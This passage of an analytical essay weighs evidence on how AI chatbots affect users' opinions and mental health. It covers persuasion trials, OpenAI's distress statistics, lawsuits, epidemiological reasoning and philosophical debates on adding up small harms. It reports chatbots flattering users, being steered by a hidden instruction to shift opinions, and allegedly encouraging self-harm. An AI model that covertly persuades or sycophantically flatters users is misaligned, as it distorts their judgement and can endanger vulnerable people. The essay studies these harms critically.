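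The effects may also be weaker in a quarrel, because models seem to persuade largely by supplying facts, and the user knows far more about the quarrel than the model does. People's opinions about a sister they have known for thirty years are also likely to be firmer than their opinions about basic income. Yet people do defer to AI on some emotional judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI with a built-in bias. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

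The fading of effects on opinions offers less protection in personal matters. If someone's opinion about basic income shifts but is back where it was after two months, the shift has probably affected nothing, unless there was a vote in between. But someone who gets advice about a friendship may act on it the next morning, before its influence fades.

### Why the one-point estimate can't simply be multiplied

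The hidden instruction had an estimated effect of one percentage point, which would be a million people among 100 million users. But the interval around that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result could be anything from 1.6 million people moving away from the chatbot's position to 3.7 million moving towards it. The trial's yes-or-no question was too coarse a measure to distinguish a small effect from none. The trial therefore doesn't show that the instruction was harmless, since a shift of 3.7 points would decide many elections.

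Only a larger trial would narrow this range; having more users would not, because they would all receive the same instruction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of one point, a trial with the same design would need about 37,000 people to complete it, instead of the 2,566 who did.

The three-question result is more precise and passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, so it is better evidence that the instruction had some effect. But the effect of 0.034 SD is a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, and it cannot be converted into a number of people who changed sides without knowing how many were close to the line between the two sides.

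The sum also ignores the direction in which people moved. The chatbot argued against basic income with its supporters and for it with its opponents, so the one point combines opposite movements that would largely cancel out across a whole country. A company that wanted more support for basic income would argue for it with everyone, but could win over only those who did not already support it. In the hidden-persuasion group, that was about 40% of people. A true shift of one point among them would be a shift of 0.4 points overall.

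Finally, the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week with the chatbot and added features to bring up the economy. In ordinary use, most people would encounter the argument less often, unless the company made the chatbot raise it more.

Multiplying the effect by a number of people is safer when the trial measured it well and those people resemble its participants. If a million such people each had one open conversation like the one in the trial, the number taking the chatbot's side immediately afterwards would rise by between 169,000 and 249,000. It would be harder to estimate how many people ever have such a conversation. Many people use chatbots for emotional support, but no trial has yet measured how a commercial model's default tendency affects the opinions people form about their own lives.

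## How small average shifts become population-level risk

A change too slight for any one person to notice can still alter how many people in a population are seriously unwell. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, explained why in 1985, mostly with examples from heart disease. His reasoning applies to anything that affects everybody slightly, such as a tendency that a chatbot shows with all its users.

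### Causes of cases and causes of rates

Rose separated two questions that doctors tend to treat as one: why one person falls ill and her neighbour doesn't, and why an illness is common in one population and rare in another. He compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two groups, London civil servants and Kenyan nomads. Blood pressure varied about as much within each group, probably for similar, mainly genetic reasons, but the whole London distribution was higher. Someone who studied only the civil servants could explain why one had higher blood pressure than another without knowing why high blood pressure was so common in London.

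A cause can therefore explain very little about who falls ill and still account for nearly all the cases. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and grade of job together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers never die of it. Yet 95% of the deaths were among smokers. In the same way, health, money and marriage will explain most of the differences in distress between users of one chatbot, even if the chatbot has made all of them slightly more distressed.

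Rose also showed that many people at slight risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In his figures on Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 and over had about 1% of the births and 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 51% of the affected babies because they had so many of the births. A measure that does a population a lot of good may therefore offer almost nothing to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. For example, most people wear seat belts all their lives without ever needing one.

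Whether the same holds for chatbots depends on how the risk is distributed. Suppose 2% of 100 million users are vulnerable and have a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm, while everyone else has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The vulnerable group then has 20,000 cases and the rest have 98,000. If the risk for everyone else is only 1 in 100,000, the rest have 980 cases, and a company that protected the vulnerable 2% would prevent nearly all the harm. Delusions seem more likely to follow this second pattern. Bad advice about quarrels seems more likely to follow the first, since the experiments on flattery found effects across most kinds of people.

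### The same average with very different results

Suppose that distress follows the bell-shaped normal curve used earlier, and that 5% of users are above the threshold for severe distress. The threshold is then 1.645 SD above the average. If a model makes everybody 0.05 SD more distressed, or one point on a 100-point scale with an SD of 20, the threshold is only 1.595 SD above the new average. About 5.54% of users are then above it, which is roughly 540,000 more people per 100 million users.

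The best trials so far could easily miss a shift of this size. In the four-week trial of warmer and colder models, the confidence interval for emotional health reached 0.05 SD in either direction. An improvement of 0.05 SD would lower the share in severe distress to 4.5%, or about half a million fewer people.

The number of cases depends on more than the average shift. In every row of the table below, users become 0.05 SD more distressed on average.

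| Who is affected, and by how much | Share in severe distress afterwards | Additional people per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.05 SD | 5.5% | 540,000 |
| A random 5% of users, by 1 SD | 6.0% | 1.05 million |
| A random 2% of users, by 2.5 SD | 6.5% | 1.5 million |
| A random 1% of users, by 5 SD | 5.9% | 950,000 |
| 5% of users, all less than 1 SD below the line, by 1 SD | 10% | 5 million |
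| The 5% already above the line, by 1 SD | 5% | None |

Concentrating the shift in fewer people produces more cases at first, because a large shift moves many of them past the threshold. Beyond about 2.5 SD, the number of cases falls because the shift is already enough for nearly everyone who receives it, and concentrating it further only reduces how many people do. Which people are affected matters even more. The last row adds no cases, but it may be the worst outcome in the table because the five million people who were already in the most distress become much worse.

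A model can also produce new cases of severe distress without moving the average. If it makes a random half of its users 0.2 SD better and the other half 0.2 SD worse, the share in severe distress rises to 5.3%, which adds 340,000 people per 100 million. A company that reported only average well-being would miss this increase.

The count of 540,000 new cases can make the change in each person sound larger than it is. When everyone shifts by 0.05 SD, each new case was already within a point of the line, and a person who moves one point has not had a breakdown. But the same shift also increases the number of people with more severe distress. If 0.1% of users lie above a more extreme line, the shift raises their share to about 0.118%, a relative increase of 18%, compared with 11% at the original line. Real distress may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, so these figures show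 the direction of the effect better than its size.

### What OpenAI counted

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table gives these rates, with head counts based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
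|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the head counts can't be added together. Applied to ChatGPT's November 2026 audience of 1.2 billion, the same rates would give 840,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other groups. But OpenAI warned that the rates could change substantially as its methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable. Researchers were still relying on the 2025 figures a year later.

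Rare conditions are also hard to count, because false alarms can outnumber real cases even when a detector is rarely wrong about healthy people. Suppose that 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and that the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.145% of users, close to the published figure, and more than two-thirds of those will be false alarms. The detector will also miss people in danger who never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged the problem of false alarms but did not state the detector's error rates.

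A weekly rate is also a poor guide to how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week.

The attachment figure is the least precisely defined of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it as evidence that some users have developed, or may develop, pathological emotional dependence, meaning intense craving, submission and self-deception. OpenAI's category was broader and included a potential preference for the model at the expense of real relationships or obligations. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, which found that the studies did not establish either true psychological attachment or a behavioural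 addiction.

### How many would have been in distress anyway

None of these rates measures harm that ChatGPT caused. To estimate that, researchers would need a second rate:

additional cases = users × (rate with the chatbot − rate the same people would have had without it).

OpenAI estimated only the first rate in the brackets, and the second is certainly not zero. In a 2023 government survey, about one in five American high school students said they had considered attempting suicide (AJMC, 2026), and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Suppose that 1% of adults plan suicide at some point in a given year and that each does so for eight weeks. In any one week, 0.15% of adults would be planning suicide, which matches OpenAI's figure without any contribution from a chatbot.

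Gawel reported that distressed people are more likely to turn to AI for help, so ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the population.

The rates are still useful because they show how many people a bad reply could reach at a dangerous moment. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million would not give a reliable estimate of how many people get a poor reply each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The standard itself is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

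### Case reports and lawsuits

Most of what the public knows about grave harm comes from individual cases. Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's suicide. The Australian Psychological Society reported on one such family, who allege that ChatGPT guided an American high school student towards taking his own life. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the family of a teenager who had formed an emotional relationship with a chatbot. In November 2025, seven lawsuits claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions, according to an Associated Press report listed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). A lawsuit over Google's Gemini followed in March 2026.

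These are allegations, and a court has to decide each one on its own evidence. But the cases may produce complete records of what a model wrote to a person over weeks or months, which statistics can't provide. If those records show a model encouraging someone in danger, the model failed, whether or not that person would otherwise have survived. A handful of lawsuits can't show how common such failures are.

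*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 reports with enough information on severity, 35 (57%) described a suicide and 12 (20%) a psychiatric hospitalisation. Reports about minors described a death more often than reports about adults (90% compared with 49%). The researchers coded articles rather than events, so a death that several newspapers covered counts several times.

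The 61 reports relied mostly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents. Chung and colleagues did not try to verify the cases and had no count of users from which to calculate a rate. News editors also choose the most shocking events, so a death is more likely to be reported than a month of worse sleep. The researchers warn in an article for Stuff that the numbers reflect what gets reported, not how often such things happen.

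Surveys find milder but much more frequent problems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That would be a very large number of young people if each meant it literally, but the survey answers don't show whether the chatbot urged self-harm, played a role the user had asked for, or replied clumsily to someone who was already thinking about it. Researchers would need the conversations to tell these apart.

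In October 2026, the headline of *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) stated that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm. The article covers a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* from Northeastern University London and King's College London, which draws on existing research and does not follow a new group of users. The paper links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts, and also mentions possible benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. It strengthens the case that these outcomes occur but adds no estimate of how often a chatbot causes them.

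A much larger review, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, came out in August 2026. It covers 119 papers and, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), lists 22 kinds of harm. The reviewers called the conceptual work on harms speculative and wrote that it remains unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users.

### What medical records add

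Medical records have one advantage over news reports, because a clinician has examined the patient. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients, according to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*. They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, and Futurism reports that chatbot use appeared to have worsened the symptoms of dozens of patients, particularly those prone to delusions or mania. The researchers also found cases involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating.

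The study included only patients and had no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots, so Fortune (2026) was generous in calling it one of the first population-based studies of the problem. Even if each of the 181 notes described a different patient, they would cover only 0.3% of the patients. That figure could be far too low, because clinicians who never ask about chatbots will have nothing to record. The notes could also exaggerate the harm, because clinicians have little reason to record that a chatbot helped a patient through a bad night.

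NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* reports that Østergaard's team found more such notes over time. The increase may reflect more harm, but more people were also using chatbots, and news coverage may have prompted clinicians to ask about them.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* is an American study of "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that seem to worsen through conversations with a chatbot. It found a prevalence of 0.013% among patients with a psychosis diagnosis, and cases were most common in people having their first episode. The paper says this figure converges with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the study's figure is a share of patients with psychosis, while OpenAI's are shares of ChatGPT users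 and messages.

The same study found a high number of cases after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. A single change affecting many users at once would produce this pattern, but so would growth in ChatGPT's audience or greater awareness among doctors. The researchers say their design cannot establish the cause.

### Surveys of whole populations

The closest evidence at the population level comes from surveys of depression. In a 2026 study described by the Harvard Kennedy School, Roy Perlis of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that American adults who used AI daily had more depressive symptoms than non-users. Like other such comparisons, the study can't show whether AI caused the symptoms.

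Another American study addressed that question by emulating a trial. In this kind of study, researchers specify the randomised trial they would ideally run, then approximate it with existing data. For example, they might start with people who were not yet using AI regularly, match those who later did with similar people who did not, and compare their depression afterwards. According to the HMP Global Learning Network, the study found no evidence that regular AI use causes depression and no significant difference in the effect between groups.

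The result is reassuring about AI use in general, because it counts against a large average effect on depression. It also suggests that at least part of the association in the Perlis study comes from differences between people who use AI and people who don't. But regular users include people who only write code or translate letters, so a harm limited to those who seek comfort might not show up in the average. Matching can also miss differences that the survey did not measure. The investigators say that people with psychiatric conditions or few social ties may still be at risk.

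### Finding an effect when nearly everyone uses the product

About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Researchers can still find non-users, but non-users are becoming a less suitable comparison group as those who remain are increasingly old, poor or firmly opposed to chatbots.

Rose's solution was to compare places or periods in which exposure differs. Within Scotland, he found no relation between soft drinking water and deaths from heart disease, because nearly all the water was soft. Across the whole United Kingdom, however, areas with softer water had more of these deaths. Such comparisons can also mislead. Marmot notes that a population with more smokers may have more lung cancer without the smokers being the ones who get it, and regions with soft water may differ from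 others in diet or income.

Comparing suicide rates before and after ChatGPT's release would provide even weaker evidence. Suppose a country has 50,000 suicides a year, and the number normally rises or falls by 3%, or 1,500, from year to year. If chatbots caused or prevented 500 deaths, the change would be too small to distinguish from that variation. Whether the national rate stays flat or rises is therefore poor evidence of whether chatbots are causing suicides.

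A company could learn much more by releasing a new model to different regions on randomly chosen dates. Researchers would compare crisis line calls, psychiatric admissions and prescriptions between regions that already had the model and regions still waiting for it. They would need only regional totals, so nobody would have to connect a patient's records with their conversations. The comparison would also include people who don't use the chatbot but whose friends do, whom a trial that assigns individuals would usually miss.

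Researchers could also randomly offer half of a large group an app that limits chatbot use, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they accepted it. The drawback is that this requires a very large study. If only one person in five changes their use, an effect of 0.05 SD in those people becomes an average difference of 0.01 SD between the groups, and each group needs about 157,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

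The required sample size also depends on the outcome measured. With full participation, detecting an average shift of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people per group. Detecting the resulting rise in severe distress from 5% to 5.5% takes about 27,000 per group, because recording only whether each person is above a cutoff discards information in their scores. If 15 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, a trial would have to follow about 11 million people per group for a year to detect a 10% increase. Only a large AI company has that many users, and it doesn't normally know which of them have died.

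### Is it a public health emergency?

Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said at a conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in October 2026, "We are in a public health emergency." The institute was a partner in the event. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that she added that even the companies do not understand the psychological damage their products can do.

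At a conference organised by the AI Psychological Research Coalition, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein presented a survey of more than 2,000 American middle school pupils. Roughly two to four pupils in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. That is a reason to study those children closely, although the survey doesn't show whether they preferred people before they had chatbots.

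SmarterArticles also raises the obvious objection that the emergency may be advocacy presented as science. Several of the conference's backers are campaigning groups, and the coalition describes its review of the research as a joint effort "to bridge research and advocacy". Critics have a stronger argument in the emulated trial. In its account of that study, the HMP Global Learning Network advises doctors not to regard AI use alone as a major population-level risk factor for depression for now.

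Other researchers use more cautious terms. Experts at a workshop for the World Health Organization in January 2026 recommended treating generative AI as a public mental health concern, and *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on delusions and chatbots, calls it an emerging one. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* warns that growing use "may trigger" a public health crisis. These descriptions fit the evidence better than "emergency". There have been grave cases, and a huge number of people are exposed, but nobody has shown that chatbots have caused a rise in severe distress or suicide.

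Not knowing the average effect is still a reason to act, because a harmful shift of 0.05 SD could affect half a million people per 100 million users before anyone detected it. It is first a reason to measure the effect, and the coalition's plan includes shared research infrastructure and work on safety testing.

The appropriate measures depend on where the risk lies. Rose distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the most susceptible people, from a population strategy, which changes what everyone is exposed to. Detecting a conversation about suicide and switching it to a safer model is an example of the first, while making the model less sycophantic for all users is an example of the second. The workshop's recommendation to cover all generative AI, including general assistants not designed for mental health, is similar to a population strategy.

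A population strategy can do harm when each person has little to gain. Rose's example was clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people in a large trial than it saved, even though its fatal complications affected only about one person in a thousand each year. He thought it reasonable to presume that removing an unnatural exposure is safe, but wanted good evidence before anyone added something new. Suppose a company adds a crisis line's number to every sad conversation. If one person in 10,000 finds help they would otherwise have missed, but one in 1,000 feels dismissed and stops talking about their troubles, ten people withdraw for each one helped. Toning down flattery is closer to removing an exposure, but some users were distressed when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which suggests that a company should test this too.

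## Whether many slight harms can outweigh a few grave ones

A company could know exactly what a change to its model would do and still be unsure whether to make it. Suppose it can release a warmer model or a cooler one. The warmer model comforts 100 million people, raising each person's well-being by 0.1 point for a year on the 100-point scale used earlier, too little for anyone to notice. It also harms 1,000 people, who each lose 50 points for a year. The cooler model has neither effect.

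The warmer model produces 10 million points of comfort and 50,000 points of harm, so on a simple sum it comes out ahead by 200 to one. But if the company chooses the cooler model, 1,000 people will be spared a terrible harm, and nobody will notice the comfort they missed. Philosophers disagree about whether the company should add up comfort and harm across people at all.

### The harmless torturers

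Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, argues that changes nobody notices still count, so they can be included in a sum of harms. He imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times a day. The victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, but is in severe pain by evening. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts very wrongly.

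Chatbots could do harm in both ways. If one company's model makes someone imperceptibly more dependent in each of a thousand conversations, the company is like the torturer who turns the switch every time. If several companies' models each leave people a little less satisfied with their friends, the companies are more like the Harmless Torturers, who each add imperceptibly to every victim's pain.

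A company that makes one small change to everybody's mood is in a different position, because its own contribution never adds up to anything severe. Parfit also has a case for this, in which only one torturer turns up for work one morning and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses the button once. Some people think he does nothing wrong, since he is not part of a group that causes the suffering. Parfit disagrees, because he can't see why it should matter whether a person adds to harm done by other people or by nature. If he is right, a company can't excuse making people's moods slightly worse by pointing out that debt and loneliness caused the rest of their distress. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* even suggests that it may sometimes be permissible to kill someone who would otherwise inflict a tiny harm on each of a great many people.

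### Can a harm be too small to notice?

Parfit argues, against the obvious objection, that pain can get worse without feeling worse. He imagines a thousand wounded men in a desert. A thousand other people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the men share it equally. Suppose that once the men have had a tenth of a pint each, they can't notice an extra thousandth. If a change that nobody notices can't relieve thirst, the 101st pint does no good, nor does any later pint. A man who drinks a whole pint would then be as thirsty as one who drinks a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

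To avoid this conclusion, one must accept either that pain can ease without anyone noticing or that pain can be greatly reduced by a series of steps, none of which makes it less bad. Parfit accepts the first, because people make small mistakes when they report their experiences. He adds that those who prefer the second must still admit that acts can be wrong because of what they do together. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore such effects, but calls Parfit's three main arguments, including the one about unnoticed pain, "highly questionable".

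If the objection is right that an unnoticeable loss is no harm, then an unnoticeable comfort is no benefit, and the company has no benefit to users to weigh against the harm the warmer model does to 1,000 people.

Many effects that are slight on average also consist of changes that people notice, such as the extra cases of severe distress in the previous section. The same is true of effects on judgement. If flattery leads one user in 10,000 to end a friendship they would have kept, 10,000 friendships end among 100 million users. The users who ended them notice the loss, but not what caused it. Parfit compares such harms to a dose of radiation that causes cancer many years later.

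Parfit also warns against ignoring very small chances. If a reactor component has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, the risk sounds negligible, but with enough components and reactors, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. Although he concedes that one can plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, no one can plausibly deny that a small chance is a chance.

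### Adding harms across people

Utilitarians think the company should choose whatever produces the greatest total well-being, and so should release the warmer model. They reason that each person's small comfort counts equally, no matter how many others have already received the same comfort.

One argument that many slight harms can outweigh a grave one proceeds by small steps. Most people would let one person die to save a great many from paralysis. They might then let those people be paralysed to save vastly more from something a little milder, and so on down to a headache. If each step leads to something worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then some number of headaches is worse than a death. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, notes that most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, accept this kind of conclusion.

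T. M. Scanlon denies that many slight harms can outweigh a grave one. In his best-known example, Jones is lying in the transmitter room of a television station with equipment on his arm, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would annoy millions of viewers by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should not wait, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post written during that year's tournament, drily doubts that most people would agree.

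Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing it. People must object on their own behalf, so the viewers can't combine their annoyance into one large complaint. The company should therefore choose the cooler model, because the biggest complaint against that model is a loss of 0.1 point, while someone harmed by the warmer model loses 50 points.

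Comparing people one at a time gives stranger results when everyone's harm is grave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example based on Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has the larger complaint, but sparing that person and letting the million suffer seems wrong. Contractualists have replies, such as treating the two complaints as equally strong and letting the number of people break the tie, but this makes numbers count only among people with similar amounts at stake.

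### Counting only comparable claims

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a middle view, on which we may add up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) gives a test for which claims are strong enough. A person may pay to avoid becoming paraplegic rather than to save a stranger's life, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

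In a survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve cites, 64% gave this pair of answers. Only 4% thought that enough cases of either condition could outweigh a death, and 31% thought that neither could. Most of the respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey shows little about what the public thinks.

On the middle view, the company should choose the cooler model, because nobody could decently insist on a comfort they wouldn't notice if it meant a stranger lost 50 points. The answer changes if the benefits are larger. The table also includes a case in which the warmer model relieves 100,000 people of severe depression, a gain of 25 points each for a year, while still badly harming 1,000 others.

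| How the company decides | Slight comfort for 100 million | Relief from severe depression for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up all gains and losses | Warmer model | Warmer model |
| Compares claims one at a time | Cooler model | Cooler model |
| Adds up only comparable claims | Cooler model | Warmer model |

On the middle view, awkwardly, a new option can change which of two existing options is right. Suppose a health service can save either 1,000 people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and that it should save the billion. It then discovers that it could save one person from death instead. A lost finger is too slight to count against a death, so the service should now treat the 1,000 people, even though it still won't save the dying person. Voorhoeve compares this to a promise, which can rule out some options even when there is good enough reason to break it. Patrick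 Tomlin argues that the view breaks plausible rules of consistency, while Mann defends it in *The relevance view*.

Voorhoeve's treatment of minor illnesses is more useful to a company. Colds are trivial, but a few turn into life-threatening lung infections, so treating colds can prevent grave harm. Similarly, a warmer model that slightly comforts 100 million people might keep 2,000 of them from a serious breakdown. Those 2,000 would then have claims comparable to those of the 1,000 people the model harms, and the middle view could favour the warmer model. But one prevented breakdown per 50,000 people is far too small an effect for any of the trials described earlier to detect.

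Voorhoeve also notes that when Oregon officials ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness in 1990, they outraged the public by recommending capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis. A company that defended its 1,000 cases by citing the total comfort its model provided could expect a similar response. Its position would be weaker than the officials' because it would have caused the harm. Voorhoeve discusses only harms that arise naturally.

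### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Before the release, nobody knows which 1,000 people will be harmed, though the argument so far has treated them as identifiable people who could object. If all 100 million users face the same risk, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 50 points. That is an expected loss of 0.0005 points, compared with a gain of 0.1 points from the comfort. Everyone then has reason to want the warmer model for their own sake.

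The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. He would have been better off in a city without cars, but the small risk was worth taking beforehand, which is why people accept driving. Most contractualists, now including Scanlon, judge risky policies at least partly by people's prospects before the outcome is known. But if everyone faces the same risk, judging by prospects gives the same answer as the utilitarian sum, and contractualism loses much of what distinguished it from utilitarianism.

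Users don't all face the same risk. Suppose the 1,000 victims all come from a group of 10,000 people with a history of psychosis. Each person in that group then has a one in ten chance of grave harm, which is an expected loss of 5 points, and can object to the warmer model before its release. Other people bear a risk but get none of the comfort, such as a friend who never receives an apology because a chatbot flattered the person who owed it.

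Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that people can have a strong complaint even if nobody can identify them. He compares two ways of stopping a disaster, each of which would kill one of 40 million Californians. A dust cloud would kill the one person with a particular genetic predisposition, while a roulette wheel would pick a victim at random. In both cases, the alternative is that a man in Florida would lose his leg. Steuwer thinks the government must not release the dust, because the person with the predisposition is certain to die, but that it may use the wheel, because nobody faces more than a tiny chance of dying.

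On his view, it matters why the warmer model harms some users and not others. If the cause is a trait those users already have, the company can't excuse itself by saying that each user faced only a tiny risk. If the cause is chance, such as which words the model happens to pick on a user's bad night, each user's complaint is much weaker.

A company might also choose the warmer model by weighing everyone's prospects and still owe more to a person it can see is in trouble. Frances Kamm's example is a city that lets ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Many people accept that policy but would not accept one forbidding drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them. Similarly, the fact that warmth is better on average would not justify the company in keeping up the warm tone with a user who was plainly becoming deluded.

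### Whether shared harm is worse than scattered harm

With a single model, the number of people harmed may depend on chance. Suppose the warmer model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that gravely harms 10,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody. The expected number harmed is still 1,000. This gamble has practical dangers, such as overloading crisis lines. Philosophers and economists also dispute whether, apart from such dangers, it is worse than gravely harming 1,000 people for certain.

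Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risk equally. Suppose a town of 1,000 people can either let one particular person die or give everyone an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Equal risk is fairer, but it brings a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Someone who cares most about avoiding large losses will prefer to let the one person die.

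Keeney assumed that risks were independent, and *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extended his analysis to linked ones. If one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another has a 1 in 4 chance, the chance that both die is 1 in 8 when the risks are independent and 1 in 4 when they are as closely linked as possible. But sharing risk more equally need not make large losses more likely if the two people tend not to suffer at the same time. AI models with opposite faults might have this effect.

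Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, rejects the idea that a risk is worse because everyone shares it. If everyone will do equally well or equally badly, he argues, the population is like one person taking a gamble, and we should follow what each person would want for themselves. He finds the fear of catastrophe convincing only when a disaster would also endanger future generations, whom the calculation should already include.

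His method can even favour a shared fate. For each possible outcome, it finds the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels over the possible outcomes. The level can be calculated in a way that penalises inequality, for example by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. Suppose two friends each have an even chance of ending up at 100 or at 0. If they share a fate, the possible outcomes are worth 100 and 0, which average 50. If one does well exactly when the other does badly, the average square root is always 5, so the value is 25. If their fates are independent, the average value is 37.5.

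This reasoning applies better to a slight change in everyone's mood than to the company's gamble, in which 10,000 people would suffer gravely and almost 100 million would not. Applied to that gamble, the same formula gives almost the same value to a 10% chance of 10,000 victims as to a certainty of 1,000. Steuwer's argument that a death is just as tragic for the person who dies, however many others die too, supports a similar conclusion.

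Evidence on what people prefer is mixed. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, most people given a version of Keeney's choice seemed to want to avoid catastrophes. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich's review of later research, found more evidence against such a preference than for it. The strongest reasons to avoid correlated harm are therefore practical.

### Who answers for the harm

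A supervisor can judge a counsellor's advice by asking whether a competent colleague would have said the same. A supervisor who applied this test to a model's replies one at a time might find no fault in any of them. For example, it is reasonable to tell a user to wait a few days before writing to a friend. But the model may give this advice too often, which only someone looking at thousands of conversations could see.

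The company can also detect a rare harm much more easily than a counsellor can. If a way of talking seriously harms a client in one of every 100,000 sessions, a counsellor who holds 20,000 sessions in a career has about an 82% chance of never seeing it happen. At the same rate, a company with 100 million conversations would have about 1,000 cases. We can hardly blame the counsellor for missing the pattern, but a company that could look for it and doesn't has far less excuse.

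Many raters who prefer slightly flattering replies, and many users who press the thumbs-up button, each add a little to a model's tendencies without knowing it. Parfit's principle for groups like the Harmless Torturers condemns only those who know what they are doing together, so it would excuse most of these raters and users. The company that collects the ratings and tests the model can't claim the same ignorance. If several companies know that their models are making people a little lonelier, each is responsible even if its own share is too small to notice.

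Warning users can shift some of the responsibility to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Scanlon's example of city officials who must remove hazardous waste. If they warn residents to stay indoors and one climbs a barrier out of curiosity, the officials have not wronged her. They should warn residents even if secrecy would lead to fewer injuries, because people have reason to want a say in the risks they run. By this standard, OpenAI fell short when it released the April 2025 update without announcing it. But a warning helps only if people can act on it. In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, flattery was just as effective when people knew it came from an AI.

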